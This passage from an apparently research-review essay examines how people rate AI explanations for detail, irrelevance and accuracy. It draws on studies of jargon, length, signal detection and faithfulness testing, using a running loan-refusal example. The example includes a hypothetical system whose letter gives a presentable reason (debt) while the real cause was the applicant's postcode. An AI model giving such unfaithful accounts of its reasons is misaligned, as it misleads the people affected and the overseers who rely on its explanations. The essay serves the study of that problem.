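The researchers nevertheless report a "sweet spot" at medium complexity. They ranked the combinations of form and number of features from simplest to most complex, and those towards the middle did best. The ranking was their own judgement, and it combined form and quantity in a single scale. For the most complex explanations, readers judged the detail sufficient in fewer than half of their answers. These explanations had the most features and the most elaborate form, so it is hard to believe that readers simply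 wanted more. Some may have answered "not" because the explanation was too long or too hard to follow, since the question gave them no other way to object. A scale from too little to too much detail, with a separate item for difficulty, would have distinguished these two complaints.

In an earlier study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people music recommendations with explanations on paper that varied in completeness and in soundness, which is close to faithfulness. They expected medium levels of both to be the "sweet spot". Instead, most people given that version were among those who understood the recommender least, and three of the four best scores came from people given the most complete and most sound explanations. The result is fragile because only four or five people saw each version. The medium version also lacked a diagram of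 how the whole system worked, and this omission may have hurt understanding more than the overall reduction in detail.

Kulesza and colleagues also asked participants whether the explanations were accurate about the reasons for each choice and whether they included all the important information. The two answers differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People who received complete but heavily simplified explanations noticed that the explanations were unsound, but also wrongly rated them as incomplete. A low rating for completeness may therefore come from distrust rather than missing information.

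### Asking people how much detail they want

Some researchers ask people which level of detail they prefer instead of having them rate an explanation. Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, surveyed 58 people about explanations of everyday software, not AI. Respondents chose among five levels of detail, each with a sample text about inserting images into a document. For office software, 29 of 53 chose the middle level. For browsers, 23 of 57 chose the middle level and 25 chose less detail.

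The researchers tested people's knowledge with six questions on each kind of software and found almost no correlation between knowledge and preferred detail (−0.07 for office software and −0.03 for browsers). With only 53 people, the 95% confidence interval around −0.07 runs from roughly −0.33 to 0.20, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The browser quiz was also too easy to distinguish well between levels of knowledge, since the median respondent reached the top level. Nearly half of the respondents were students, and the researchers had recruited through personal contacts.

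A preference for the middle level is also hard to interpret because its meaning depends on the other options. Obaidi and colleagues labelled their middle level "detailed" and described it as comprehensive. Most of the sleep specialists in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* chose "medium" over "brief" and "detailed". These two middle levels may contain different amounts of information. The software samples also differed in subject: the middle text covered the size and position of images, while the longest covered contrast, layers and custom scripts. Someone who never uses scripts could reject the longest text as irrelevant without finding it too detailed.

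### Can only the reader say what is enough?

If the right level of detail depends on what the reader needs, it seems that only the reader can judge it. Designers can't tell readers who feel overwhelmed that they aren't, and they do make mistakes about how much detail readers need. *Better Together?* (2024) arranged explanations in three levels and reserved the later ones for more detailed and difficult material, but some participants said the most critical information for them was in the third.

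Readers can't notice that information is missing if they don't know it exists. Suppose the lender's system had also counted the applicant's postcode, but the letter mentioned only debt. The applicant might well rate the letter as "about right", and would probably change that rating after learning about the postcode.

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested this kind of ignorance outside AI. They asked 1,261 people whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. Some read seven points covering both sides, while others read only one neutral point and the three that favoured one side. Both groups rated their information as equally adequate. The overall mean was 0.69, and the average difference between the groups was 0.00 (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.02). But compared with people who had read everything, those who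 read only the case for merging were 33 percentage points more likely to recommend it, and those who read only the case against were 32 percentage points less likely.

The evidence from AI explanations is more mixed. The 316 participants in *Explanation Navigator* saw explanations of a system that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Some saw how much each input had contributed to a score, and others saw curves showing how the score would change if one input changed. Within each group, a third had only the explanation. Another third could also ask a chatbot questions, and it told them when the explanation couldn't answer a question. The final third had a chatbot that did this and also gave them a second explanation that could answer the question.

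All participants then answered ten questions without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants who had seen only the explanation recognised 28.7% of these unanswerable questions when it was a list of inputs and 16.4% when it was a curve. Those whose chatbot had pointed out the limits recognised 49.7% and 34.3%. For the lists, this second group had also given the lower detail ratings already mentioned.

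For the curves, however, the ratings for detail did not differ significantly, even though recognition of unanswerable questions had doubled. Knowing that an explanation has a gap does not always make it seem less detailed. For the lists, people who had received second explanations were the best at recognising unanswerable questions (65.7%), yet they rated the detail higher than people who had only learned of the limits. They may have credited the first explanation with what they learned from the second.

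A reader's rating is therefore good evidence of whether the reader feels they have too little information or too much. To tell whether an explanation omits something the reader would want, someone has to compare it with a record of what the system used. Researchers could combine the two methods by asking readers to rate the detail before and after seeing the full record. Almost any summary seems to lack detail beside a full record, though, so researchers would need to compare the drop in ratings with the drop for an explanation that omitted nothing important.

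## Rating irrelevant content

A rater who agrees that an explanation "contains irrelevant details" could be objecting to any of four faults, even though irrelevant content is visible in the text and so ought to be easier to rate than missing detail. The table shows each fault as a sentence added to version A of the loan explanation, which gives the applicant's debt ratio and the lender's limit.

| Fault | Added sentence | What the designer should do |
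|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "In other words, nearly half of your income goes on debt." | Cut it |
| Off-topic fact | "We received your application on a Tuesday." | Cut it |
| Restatement of the outcome | "Your application did not qualify for approval." | Make sure that there is also a reason |
| Answer to a different question | "You can apply again in six months." | Save it for applicants who ask |

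Grice's maxims help to separate these faults. The off-topic fact breaks the maxim of relation, which is to be relevant. Repetition is relevant, but it breaks the part of the maxim of quantity that forbids saying more than the exchange requires. An explanation that only restates the outcome breaks the other part, which is to say as much as the exchange requires, because the applicant learns nothing from it. The sentence about applying again breaks the maxim of relation only because the applicant asked about something else.

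Grice doubted whether he needed the rule against saying too much, since his maxim of relation ("be relevant") might already cover it. Raters can also reasonably treat unnecessary content as irrelevant. A careful rater who takes "irrelevant" literally will give the repetitive letter a 1, while another careful rater who takes it to mean "unnecessary" will give it a 4.

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) classifies unnecessary content differently, using definitions from an earlier study of ChatGPT's answers. Redundant sentences repeat the question or another part of the answer, irrelevant ones fall outside the scope of the question, and excess ones are not needed to understand the answer. A restatement of the outcome counts as redundant because it repeats the question. That works when the explanation also gives a real reason, but removing the redundant sentences from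 a wholly circular explanation would leave nothing. "Excess" overlaps with too much detail and depends just as much on the reader.

### Why X rather than Y?

As Winikoff's example of the staff card showed, the relevance of a fact depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind. A fact matters if it separates what happened from that alternative. Suppose that the lender's limit was 50% until January, and that last year it approved the same applicant with the same debts and income. If the applicant asks why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, version A is enough and the old limit is irrelevant. But if the question is why the lender refused this year after approving last year, the answer needs the old limit, because the figure of 48% was the same in both years and can't explain the change by itself.

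Raters who see an explanation without the question have to guess what the question was. If half of them guess one of the applicant's two questions and half guess the other, their ratings of a sentence about the old limit will be sharply divided, even though they agree about every fact. Printing the full question above the explanation, including the "rather than" part, takes one line and removes this source of disagreement.

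### When raters answer backwards

Raters have to disagree with a negative statement to praise an explanation on this item, and some will tick the wrong end of the scale. A small share of such mistakes can badly distort the results. Confusion about the item was one reason Hoffman and colleagues dropped it.

Suppose that everyone who reads version A strongly disagrees that it contains irrelevant details. After reverse scoring, each 1 becomes a 5, so the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 0. Now suppose that 15% of these people misread the item and tick "strongly agree". The 15% is an invented figure, and the real share would depend on the wording and the raters. Their answers become 1s, which gives

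mean = 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 1 = 4.40

standard deviation = (5 − 1) × √(0.85 × 0.15) = 1.43

All the participants thought there was no irrelevant content, although the standard deviation of 1.43 on a five-point scale would suggest that they disagreed.

Misreading also makes good and bad explanations look more alike. A letter that everyone considers badly padded should have a reverse-scored mean of 1, but if 15% of raters answer backwards, its mean is 1.6. The gap between the two letters then shrinks from 4 points to 2.8. In general, if a share p of raters answer backwards, the gap shrinks to (1 − 2p) times its true size, disappearing at p = 0.5.

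Plotting the answers helps reveal misreading, which produces a small cluster at the far end of the scale, with few answers between it and the rest. But a minority of raters who really did object to irrelevant content would produce the same cluster. Researchers can distinguish the two by including one obviously padded explanation and one with no padding, since a rater who gets both backwards has almost certainly misread the item. A positively worded item would avoid the problem, but if every item is positive, researchers can't detect people who agree with every statement without reading it.

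### Do readers notice irrelevant material?

Raters who fully understand the item may still fail to see that part of an explanation is irrelevant. Psychologists have tested this since 2008 by adding superfluous neuroscience to explanations of human behaviour. One such behaviour was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, and the bad, circular one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the curse to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

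*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the original study. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class gave to bad explanations. It did not raise the ratings that 48 experts gave to bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

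According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018), this neuroscience was irrelevant mainly because it restated what readers already knew in terms of the brain. It was therefore closer to repetition than to an unrelated fact.

The added sentence also broke up the circular explanation, which may have made the circularity harder to spot. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) raised this objection in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* and moved the neuroscience to a separate sentence at the end. In four experiments with 385 students, the neuroscience still made explanations more appealing, and in the first experiment it did so for both good and bad explanations. Explanations with superfluous facts from the social sciences or prestigious "hard" sciences were less appealing than those with neuroscience.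 Adding pictures of brains did not increase the effect of the text.

Length has its own effect on ratings. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) separated the effect of length from that of neuroscience by lengthening some explanations with words that added nothing and shortening others. On a scale from −3 to +3, explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Quality had a larger effect, with good explanations averaging 0.58 and circular ones −0.13, a gap about three times as large as either of the others. But if these results carry over to AI explanations, the padding in version C might well raise its satisfaction score.

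In a second experiment, participants read two explanations, one good and one bad, and chose the more satisfying one or called them equal. They picked the good explanation on 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did. The drop in the last case was mostly due to the undergraduates in the sample. When participants explained their choices, 58% of comments from the groups that had seen any neuroscience mentioned it, and 84% of those treated it as a strength. In a third experiment, where people rated one explanation at a time, 24% of comments mentioned the brain, and 58% of those were favourable.

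Weisberg and colleagues noticed that neuroscience had little effect for one of their four topics, where it was in a separate sentence, and suggested that this made its irrelevance easier to see. Some participants' comments support this suggestion. But separate sentences can't be a full remedy, because Fernandez-Duque and colleagues used them throughout and still found the effect.

Väth and colleagues also put the irrelevant neuroscience in separate sentences, in an online study with 430 participants. It raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. In their earlier classroom experiment on the curse of knowledge, run over many years with 887 biology and biochemistry students, the good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to +2. Online participants with similar education also preferred the plain version for that topic. So irrelevant neuroscience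 does not always appeal, even to non-experts, and a study with a single topic could find the opposite of the general pattern. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which found a real but mild effect among laypeople.

The best-supported account of why people like material that explains nothing comes from *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025), which reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One circular explanation of why some candy gives off light when crushed was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide". Adding jargon to circular explanations raised average satisfaction from about 2.8 to 3.5. Adding it to explanations that described each step between cause and effect made no significant difference, and replacing plain words in those explanations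 with jargon lowered satisfaction.

They propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. Participants did rate circular explanations as having fewer gaps when they contained jargon, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the rise in satisfaction. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers can't have learned anything from the terms.

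The advantage of jargon shrank when people had to use the explanation. After participants tried to write their own explanations, their satisfaction with the circular ones that contained jargon fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with the plain circular ones rose slightly. Answering a follow-up question about the phenomenon also reduced the advantage. Researchers who rate AI explanations could use either task, but the raters would then have thought harder about the explanation than most applicants do about a refusal letter.

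All of these experiments measured satisfaction or overall quality, and none had participants rate irrelevance. The comments are the closest evidence, and someone who praises an explanation for naming brain areas is unlikely to mark them as irrelevant. The explanations were also about science, not the output of AI systems. A similar explanation for the loan decision could be "Our gradient-boosted classifier assigned your application a score below the approval threshold." For an applicant who already knows about the refusal, this mostly restates the decision, but it sounds like a reason. Raters should find the sentence about Tuesday much easier to mark as irrelevant.

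### Marking passages

Raters can highlight each passage that doesn't help to answer the question, instead of scoring the whole text. Suppose that 18 of 20 raters highlight the sentence about Tuesday in version C, and nine highlight the one about thousands of applications. The designer can cut the first and reconsider the second, which some applicants may find reassuring. The designer could not have identified either sentence from a mean irrelevance score of 4. Highlighting also exposes misreading, since a rater who strongly agrees that the letter is padded but highlights nothing has probably ticked the wrong box.

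If raters also label each highlighted passage as repetitive, off topic, a restatement or an answer to another question, researchers can count the four faults separately. However, the method is slow, and researchers have to decide whether raters mark words or whole sentences before they can measure agreement. Repetition is awkward to mark because either copy could be cut. Highlighting also doesn't stop readers from mistaking jargon for a reason.

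### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement into questions with written definitions and examples. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues built one with only yes-or-no questions and applied it to explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as common sense and logical fallacies. People wrote some of the explanations, and six language models from 2024 wrote the rest. Two experts and the language model GPT-4o judged 920 of them.

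Raters judged few explanations to be bad. Most of the bad ones belonged to the simplest type, which gives a choice and a reason but not necessarily evidence. Wordiness was the main fault in the models' bad explanations of this type, at about 97% for open models and 99% for closed ones. Word choice and cohesion seldom caused a failure. When human-written explanations failed, the usual reason was poor coherence.

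The order of the questions contributed to this result. Evaluators checked concision in the first stage and judged the plausibility of the evidence only if the explanation passed. A wordy explanation with implausible evidence therefore counted only as wordy. The rubric does not cover truth, so wordiness was the models' main fault only among those the evaluators looked for.

A strict yes-or-no question can also lead raters to fail an explanation for a trivial repetition. In one example, the explanations were about an argument that Luke should eat his dinner because children elsewhere are starving. The explanation marked as bad repeated details of the dinner from the question but correctly identified the argument as an appeal to emotion. The one marked as good called the argument subjective and invalid without naming the fallacy. Many readers would learn more from the explanation marked as bad.

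The two human evaluators agreed closely, at 0.86 to 0.88 on a measure designed for the rubric. But faults were rare, so evaluators who passed almost everything would agree most of the time. These figures therefore don't show that they identified the same explanations as padded. A single question on concision covered redundant, irrelevant and excess material. Asking about each separately would have taken little extra effort and shown designers what to fix.

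### Counting surplus facts

Once someone has listed the facts that an explanation needs, a computer can count the unnecessary ones. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied systems that answer questions from Wikipedia and select sentences to support each answer. Human annotators had already marked the necessary sentences. When asked for the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana, one system correctly selected a sentence that places the town in the Kalahari, but it also selected one about the size of Ghanzi and omitted the one that gives the desert's area. Only one of the two sentences it selected was among the two that were necessary.

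The usual summary, called F1, hides that distinction. It combines precision (the share of selected facts that are needed) with recall (the share of needed facts that the system selected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An explanation that gives one of two necessary facts and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. One that gives both facts plus two useless ones has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Both have an F1 score of 0.67, so F1 alone doesn't distinguish missing facts from padding. Researchers interested in padding should report precision separately.

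Counts are easy to produce and repeatable, but they may not match what readers think. When 75 participants rated the output of 15 systems, most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. Only five people rated each system, so noise in the ratings probably lowered the correlations. In a further analysis, the number of facts and the number of words grouped together, separately from every human rating, so an explanation's length was a poor substitute for asking people about it.

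Ratings of irrelevance also depend on the list of necessary facts. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, drew their list from the workings of the model. They wanted to explain why an AI fact-checker was unsure, so they extracted the three pairs of passages that seemed to matter most to its answer. Any other pair discussed in an explanation counted as extraneous. On health claims, the extraneous share was 68% for one version of their method and 53% for a version that steered the model's attention towards the chosen passages. Yet human participants ranked the first version as slightly less redundant. This could be chance, since the participants saw only 20 of the health claims, but Sun and colleagues suggest that the first version may include points outside the list that readers consider important.

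### Ranking

Those rankings come from the 12-participant study mentioned earlier, reprinted in Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The study used 120 explanations, three for each of 40 claims, and each participant ranked the explanations for ten claims. The criteria included coverage (leaving out nothing important) and non-redundancy, which correspond to the two halves of Grice's maxim of quantity.

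Ranking has a clear advantage for irrelevance because a strict rater and a lenient one can agree on which of three explanations has the least padding, even if they differ in how much they tolerate. It doesn't fully prevent backwards answers, since a hurried participant could put the most redundant explanation first. The instructions also defined non-redundancy as the absence of redundant, repeated or irrelevant information, so we can't tell from a low rank which of these faults the participant saw.

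The first-place percentages exaggerate the new method's advantage. Its explanations ranked first for non-redundancy 76% of the time, against 25% for ordinary prompting (ties bring the total above 100%). But the 76% combines two versions of the method, which would have won 67% of the time if participants had ranked at random. The mean ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.83 and 1.91 for the two versions and 2.05 for ordinary prompting. For coverage, they were 1.76, 1.78 and 1.97.

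Sun and colleagues measured agreement on non-redundancy with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, and found values from 0.005 to 0.084. These values are surprisingly low if they compare people who ranked the same explanations. With 120 rankings spread over 40 claims, about three people ranked each set, and three people ranking at random produce an average W of 0.33. The researchers probably pooled the rankings from many claims before calculating W. If so, the low values show that no method was consistently ranked least redundant across claims, but not whether people who read the same three explanations agreed about them.

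## Rating accuracy

Raters can see padding in the text, but a false statement can read exactly like a true one. The word "accuracy" is also ambiguous. Researchers use it for factual accuracy, faithfulness, the correctness of the system's decision, and disclosed reliability, which is whether the explanation shows how often the system is right. Hoffman's accuracy item covers only disclosed reliability. Raters could interpret a statement such as "the explanation is accurate" in any of the four senses.

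### Two letters with opposite answers

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year or whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. Ana has low debts and has never missed a payment, but a clerk has entered another customer's missed payment in her file, and the lender's system refuses her because of it. Her letter reads, "We refused your application because you missed a payment in March." It then states, correctly, "When our staff review the system's decisions, they uphold 93% of them."

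Ben's debt payments take 48% of his income, so the rule excludes him. The system actually refused him because of his postcode, and a separate program that writes the letters picked his debts as a presentable reason. He receives version A, which gives his debt ratio and the lender's limit.

| | Ana's letter | Ben's letter | What a rater needs in order to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the facts about the applicant true? | No | Yes | The applicant's real payment history and finances |
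| Is the reason faithful? | Yes | No | A record of how the system decided |
| Was the decision right? | No | Yes | The applicant's real history and the lender's rule |
| Does the letter show how reliable the system is? | Yes | No | The letter, and the staff reviews to check the figure |

A rater could defend either a 1 or a 5 for the accuracy of each letter. Strictly, Ben's letter is false as well as unfaithful, since the word "because" makes it a claim about the system. Using separate items to rate the facts and the reason would remove that overlap. "Right" is also ambiguous. Here it means that the decision followed the lender's rule, but it could also mean that the applicant would have failed to repay, which nobody can observe once the lender has refused the loan.

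### What raters can tell from the page

Raters who have only the letter can see whether it mentions reliability. They can also catch a contradiction, such as a debt ratio of 48% described as "below our limit of 40%", or a claim that conflicts with common knowledge. Without outside evidence, they have to guess at everything else in the table.

People judge faithfulness poorly. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people the step-by-step text that two AI models produced while solving simple maths problems. For each of 50 questions, participants picked which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. The researchers had found the correct answers by removing each sentence and letting the model continue. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when at least half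 of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, a model wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." This sentence depended on an earlier one in which the model proposed to "break this down step by step". A reader would probably have picked a different earlier sentence, which gave the same distance, but removing that one made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the original problem. The test concerned links between sentences, not reasons for a decision, but someone who rates Ben's letter is no better able to judge its accuracy, since the letter contains no intermediate steps.

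### Experts and lay raters

Some raters can check an explanation's accuracy more fully than others. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), Feustel, Rach and colleagues recruited nine AI experts and 11 lay people to rate answers to users' questions about predictions of loan approval and diabetes risk. Each of the 20 questions had two answers, one from a fixed template and one from a language model given the same information. Raters judged on a five-point scale whether the information was "accurate and grounded in the given context and data".

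The experts rated the templates' accuracy at 4.54 on average and the language model's at 3.82. The lay raters scored the language model slightly higher, at 3.79 compared with 3.59 for the templates, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), which the abstract doesn't mention. Both groups found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful.

On average, experts rated the templates 0.72 higher than the language model, but the gap shrinks to 0.44 without the explanations of how much each input counted towards the prediction. For these explanations, experts gave the templates 4.55 and the language model 2.35. The researchers had reversed the usual direction of the bars in the charts, and although they told the model, it sometimes interpreted the bars the usual way. Lay raters also scored the language model lower on these explanations (3.29 against 3.91,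 p = 0.09), so they may have noticed that something was wrong. Feustel and colleagues suggest that the templates helped lay raters by referring to the chart.

The researchers told raters to rely only on the supplied material and to count anything else as incorrect, however plausible. The scores therefore measure agreement with that material, not truth about loans or diabetes. Raters' agreement with each other on accuracy was barely better than chance, even though the researchers calculated it from the three raters in each group who agreed most. The significance tests also treated about 125 ratings of each kind of answer as independent, although they came from a handful of experts. The study is reasonable evidence that the language model misread the charts, but weak evidence about the accuracy of any single answer.

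### When raters judge the decision instead

Raters who cannot check an explanation may rate it by whether the system's answer is right. In *XplainLLM*, an early example, 50 crowdsourced raters read explanations of why a language model had chosen its answers to commonsense questions. They rated the explanations' accuracy at 0.87 out of 1 when the answer was right and 0.64 when it was wrong. But an explanation can accurately describe the reasons for a wrong answer, as Ana's letter does.

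Explanations that defend wrong answers may well contain more false statements, which is another possible cause of the gap. The study did not compare the two sets of explanations on this point. The lower score may also be based on few explanations, since the overall accuracy score of 0.84 implies that only about 13% of the ratings concerned wrong answers.

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 participants each judged eight answers to questions about short passages, four right and four wrong. Most participants also saw explanations, either highlighted words or a short text, produced by people or by software. Nobody told them which answers were right, but they could check the passage. Their ratings of an explanation's quality and helpfulness depended much more on whether the answer was right than on the type of explanation.

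Every explanation in the study supported its answer, so raters could have given the low ratings because they disliked the wrong answer or the argument for it. Pafla and colleagues recommend that future studies also pair good explanations with wrong answers and bad explanations with right ones. Ana's and Ben's letters are such a pair for faithfulness. If raters prefer Ben's letter even when they have the system's records, they are probably judging something other than faithfulness.

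Participants who found the explanations more helpful were slightly worse at judging the answers (a correlation of −0.26). Half of the answers were wrong, though, so being suspicious helped participants more than it would with a more accurate system.

### Assertive wording and length

Style also affects whether raters notice factual errors. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdsourced raters marked whether each text contained factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves. The raters missed errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the raters reported.

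An earlier part of the study included some answers that belonged to a different question. Raters marked these as less factual, although an off-topic statement can still be true. They could likewise give a loan explanation a lower accuracy score because of the version C sentence about Tuesday. The study's texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, not explanations of AI decisions. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

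Length has a similar effect on confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation and estimate the probability that the model's answer was correct. People were more confident in the answer after reading long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, than after short ones of 24 to 34 words. They were least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

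Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations, 0.57 for bare statements and about 0.6 for the models' ordinary explanations. It was 0.75 to 0.78 for the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

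Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases. This is a good reason for explanations to disclose reliability, preferably for the individual case as well as on average. Ana would have learned more from a warning that the system's confidence was low in her case than from the 93% figure.

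Newer studies have found similar shortcuts. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated the output of several language models relied heavily on its length, formality and number of citations. But citations can help readers who are able to follow them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that tied a chatbot's claims to the analysis behind them. Compared with participants who saw no explanation, those who had the citations rated correct statements as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate. Showing the program code had the same effects, but lowered the ratings of incorrect statements less.

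### Testing raters with planted errors

To test whether raters detect errors, researchers can take explanations they know to be true, put an error into half of them and ask raters to flag the false ones. The true and false versions should otherwise match in length and tone, or raters may respond to the style. Version D of the loan explanation is a poor test because it is longer than version A and sounds more authoritative. Changing only "48%" to "58%" would be better.

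*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers of scientific papers and has a useful list of errors to plant, including altered numbers, exaggerated claims and reversed conclusions or trends. Many of these contradict another passage in the same paper, so a careful reader could catch them without outside evidence. A test of loan explanations should also include errors that only the applicant's records would reveal. If only one group of raters has the records, comparing the number of errors each group catches shows how many the other group missed because it lacked the evidence.

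The share of errors that raters catch is not enough by itself, since someone who flags everything catches them all. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to flag. The usual measure of ability is d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of false explanations that raters flag and F is the share of true ones that they flag by mistake. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and higher shares give higher values. Suppose that raters flag 70% of the false explanations and 40% of the true ones. Then

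d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.40) = 0.52 − (−0.25) ≈ 0.78

A d′ of 0 means that raters can't tell true explanations from false ones. With a d′ of 0.78, a rater who saw one of each side by side would pick out the false one about 71% of the time.

Suppose that a more lenient group flags only 40% of the false explanations and 15% of the true ones. Its d′ is −0.25 − (−1.04), which is also about 0.78. The two groups are equally good at telling true from false, but the lenient group needs more convincing before it objects. If every explanation had contained a planted error, the first group would have flagged 70% and the lenient group 40%, and the first group would wrongly have seemed much more perceptive. If every explanation had been true, the lenient group would have looked better. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) makes the same point about language models,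 whose bias alone can produce high accuracy if all the test cases are of one kind.

Leniency is also worth reporting. A common measure is the criterion, c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2, which is positive for raters who are reluctant to flag. It is −0.14 for the first group and 0.64 for the second.

The same calculation works when raters judge the system's answers. Pafla's participants rejected 283 of 544 wrong answers (52%) and 29 of 544 right ones (5%), which gives a d′ of about 1.66. They could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, no doubt because they had the passage in front of them. But they were so lenient (c is about 0.78) that they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

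People judge accuracy much less well when they can't check it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates a language model's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Five groups of 25 people each saw different material with the answers. The table adds d′, calculated from the paper's published percentages.

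| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The d′ values do not support "only", because the full reasoning text did as well and every kind of explanation did better than none. The arguments for and against stand out mainly because people who read them accepted the fewest wrong answers. That may be the more important result for users, but it partly reflects greater caution. Each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18, so chance could account for most of the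 differences in d′.

### Checking claim by claim

A more direct way to measure factual accuracy is to split the explanation into separate claims and compare each with a source. Version A makes three claims, each with its own source:

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Debt payments take 48% of the applicant's income | The applicant's financial records |
| The lender's limit is 40% | The lender's written policy |
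| The system refused the application for this reason | The system's decision log |

The checker marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered by the source. "Not covered" needs its own category because a missing record does not make a claim false. Two of the three claims in Ben's letter would be right, but a score of 67% would not show that the wrong one is the reason for the refusal. Researchers should therefore report which claims failed as well as how many.

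This method might have helped Feustel's raters, who had the relevant sources but gave each answer a single overall score. Feustel and colleagues suggest trying yes-or-no or percentage judgements of factual correctness to make ratings more consistent.

Language models can do some of the checking when there are too many explanations for people to check. *NotAI.AI* (2026) used two language models to check 500 explanations from a system that detects AI-written text. Each model compared an explanation with the evidence recorded by the detector and passed it only if it met all five criteria, which included giving the correct values and adding no unsupported claims. This tested whether the explanation matched the evidence, not whether the detector was right about the text.

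One checker passed 98.6% of the explanations and the other 94.5%. They agreed on 93.8%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.10. As in the rubric study of wordy explanations, high agreement is weak evidence of reliability when nearly everything passes. One checker also came from the same model family as the system that wrote the explanations. Human checks of a sample that included planted errors would show whether either checker is reliable.

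### Testing faithfulness

Comparing an explanation with a decision log works for a lender's simple rule, but many AI systems keep no log that a person could read, so researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

One approach is to change a single factor and see whether the decision changes. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model judges the behaviour of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and then judges it again with the word "secretly" added. A faithful explanation has to mention the secrecy if the judgement changes, and should not give it as the reason otherwise.

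The lender could resubmit Ben's application with only the postcode changed. If the system now approved it, the letter about his debts would have failed the test. But a second refusal would not prove the letter faithful, because the postcode and the debts might each have been enough for a refusal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also notes that a language model can give different answers to the same input. The decision might therefore have changed by chance. Running each version many times and comparing the shares of refusals would reduce this problem, though the explanations may also vary between runs.

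Another approach is to test whether explanations help someone predict what the system will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models made the predictions, and seeing other models' explanations of their own answers eliminated between 11% and 36.5% of the predictors' mistakes. So these explanations contain information about how models decide, though they are far from complete.

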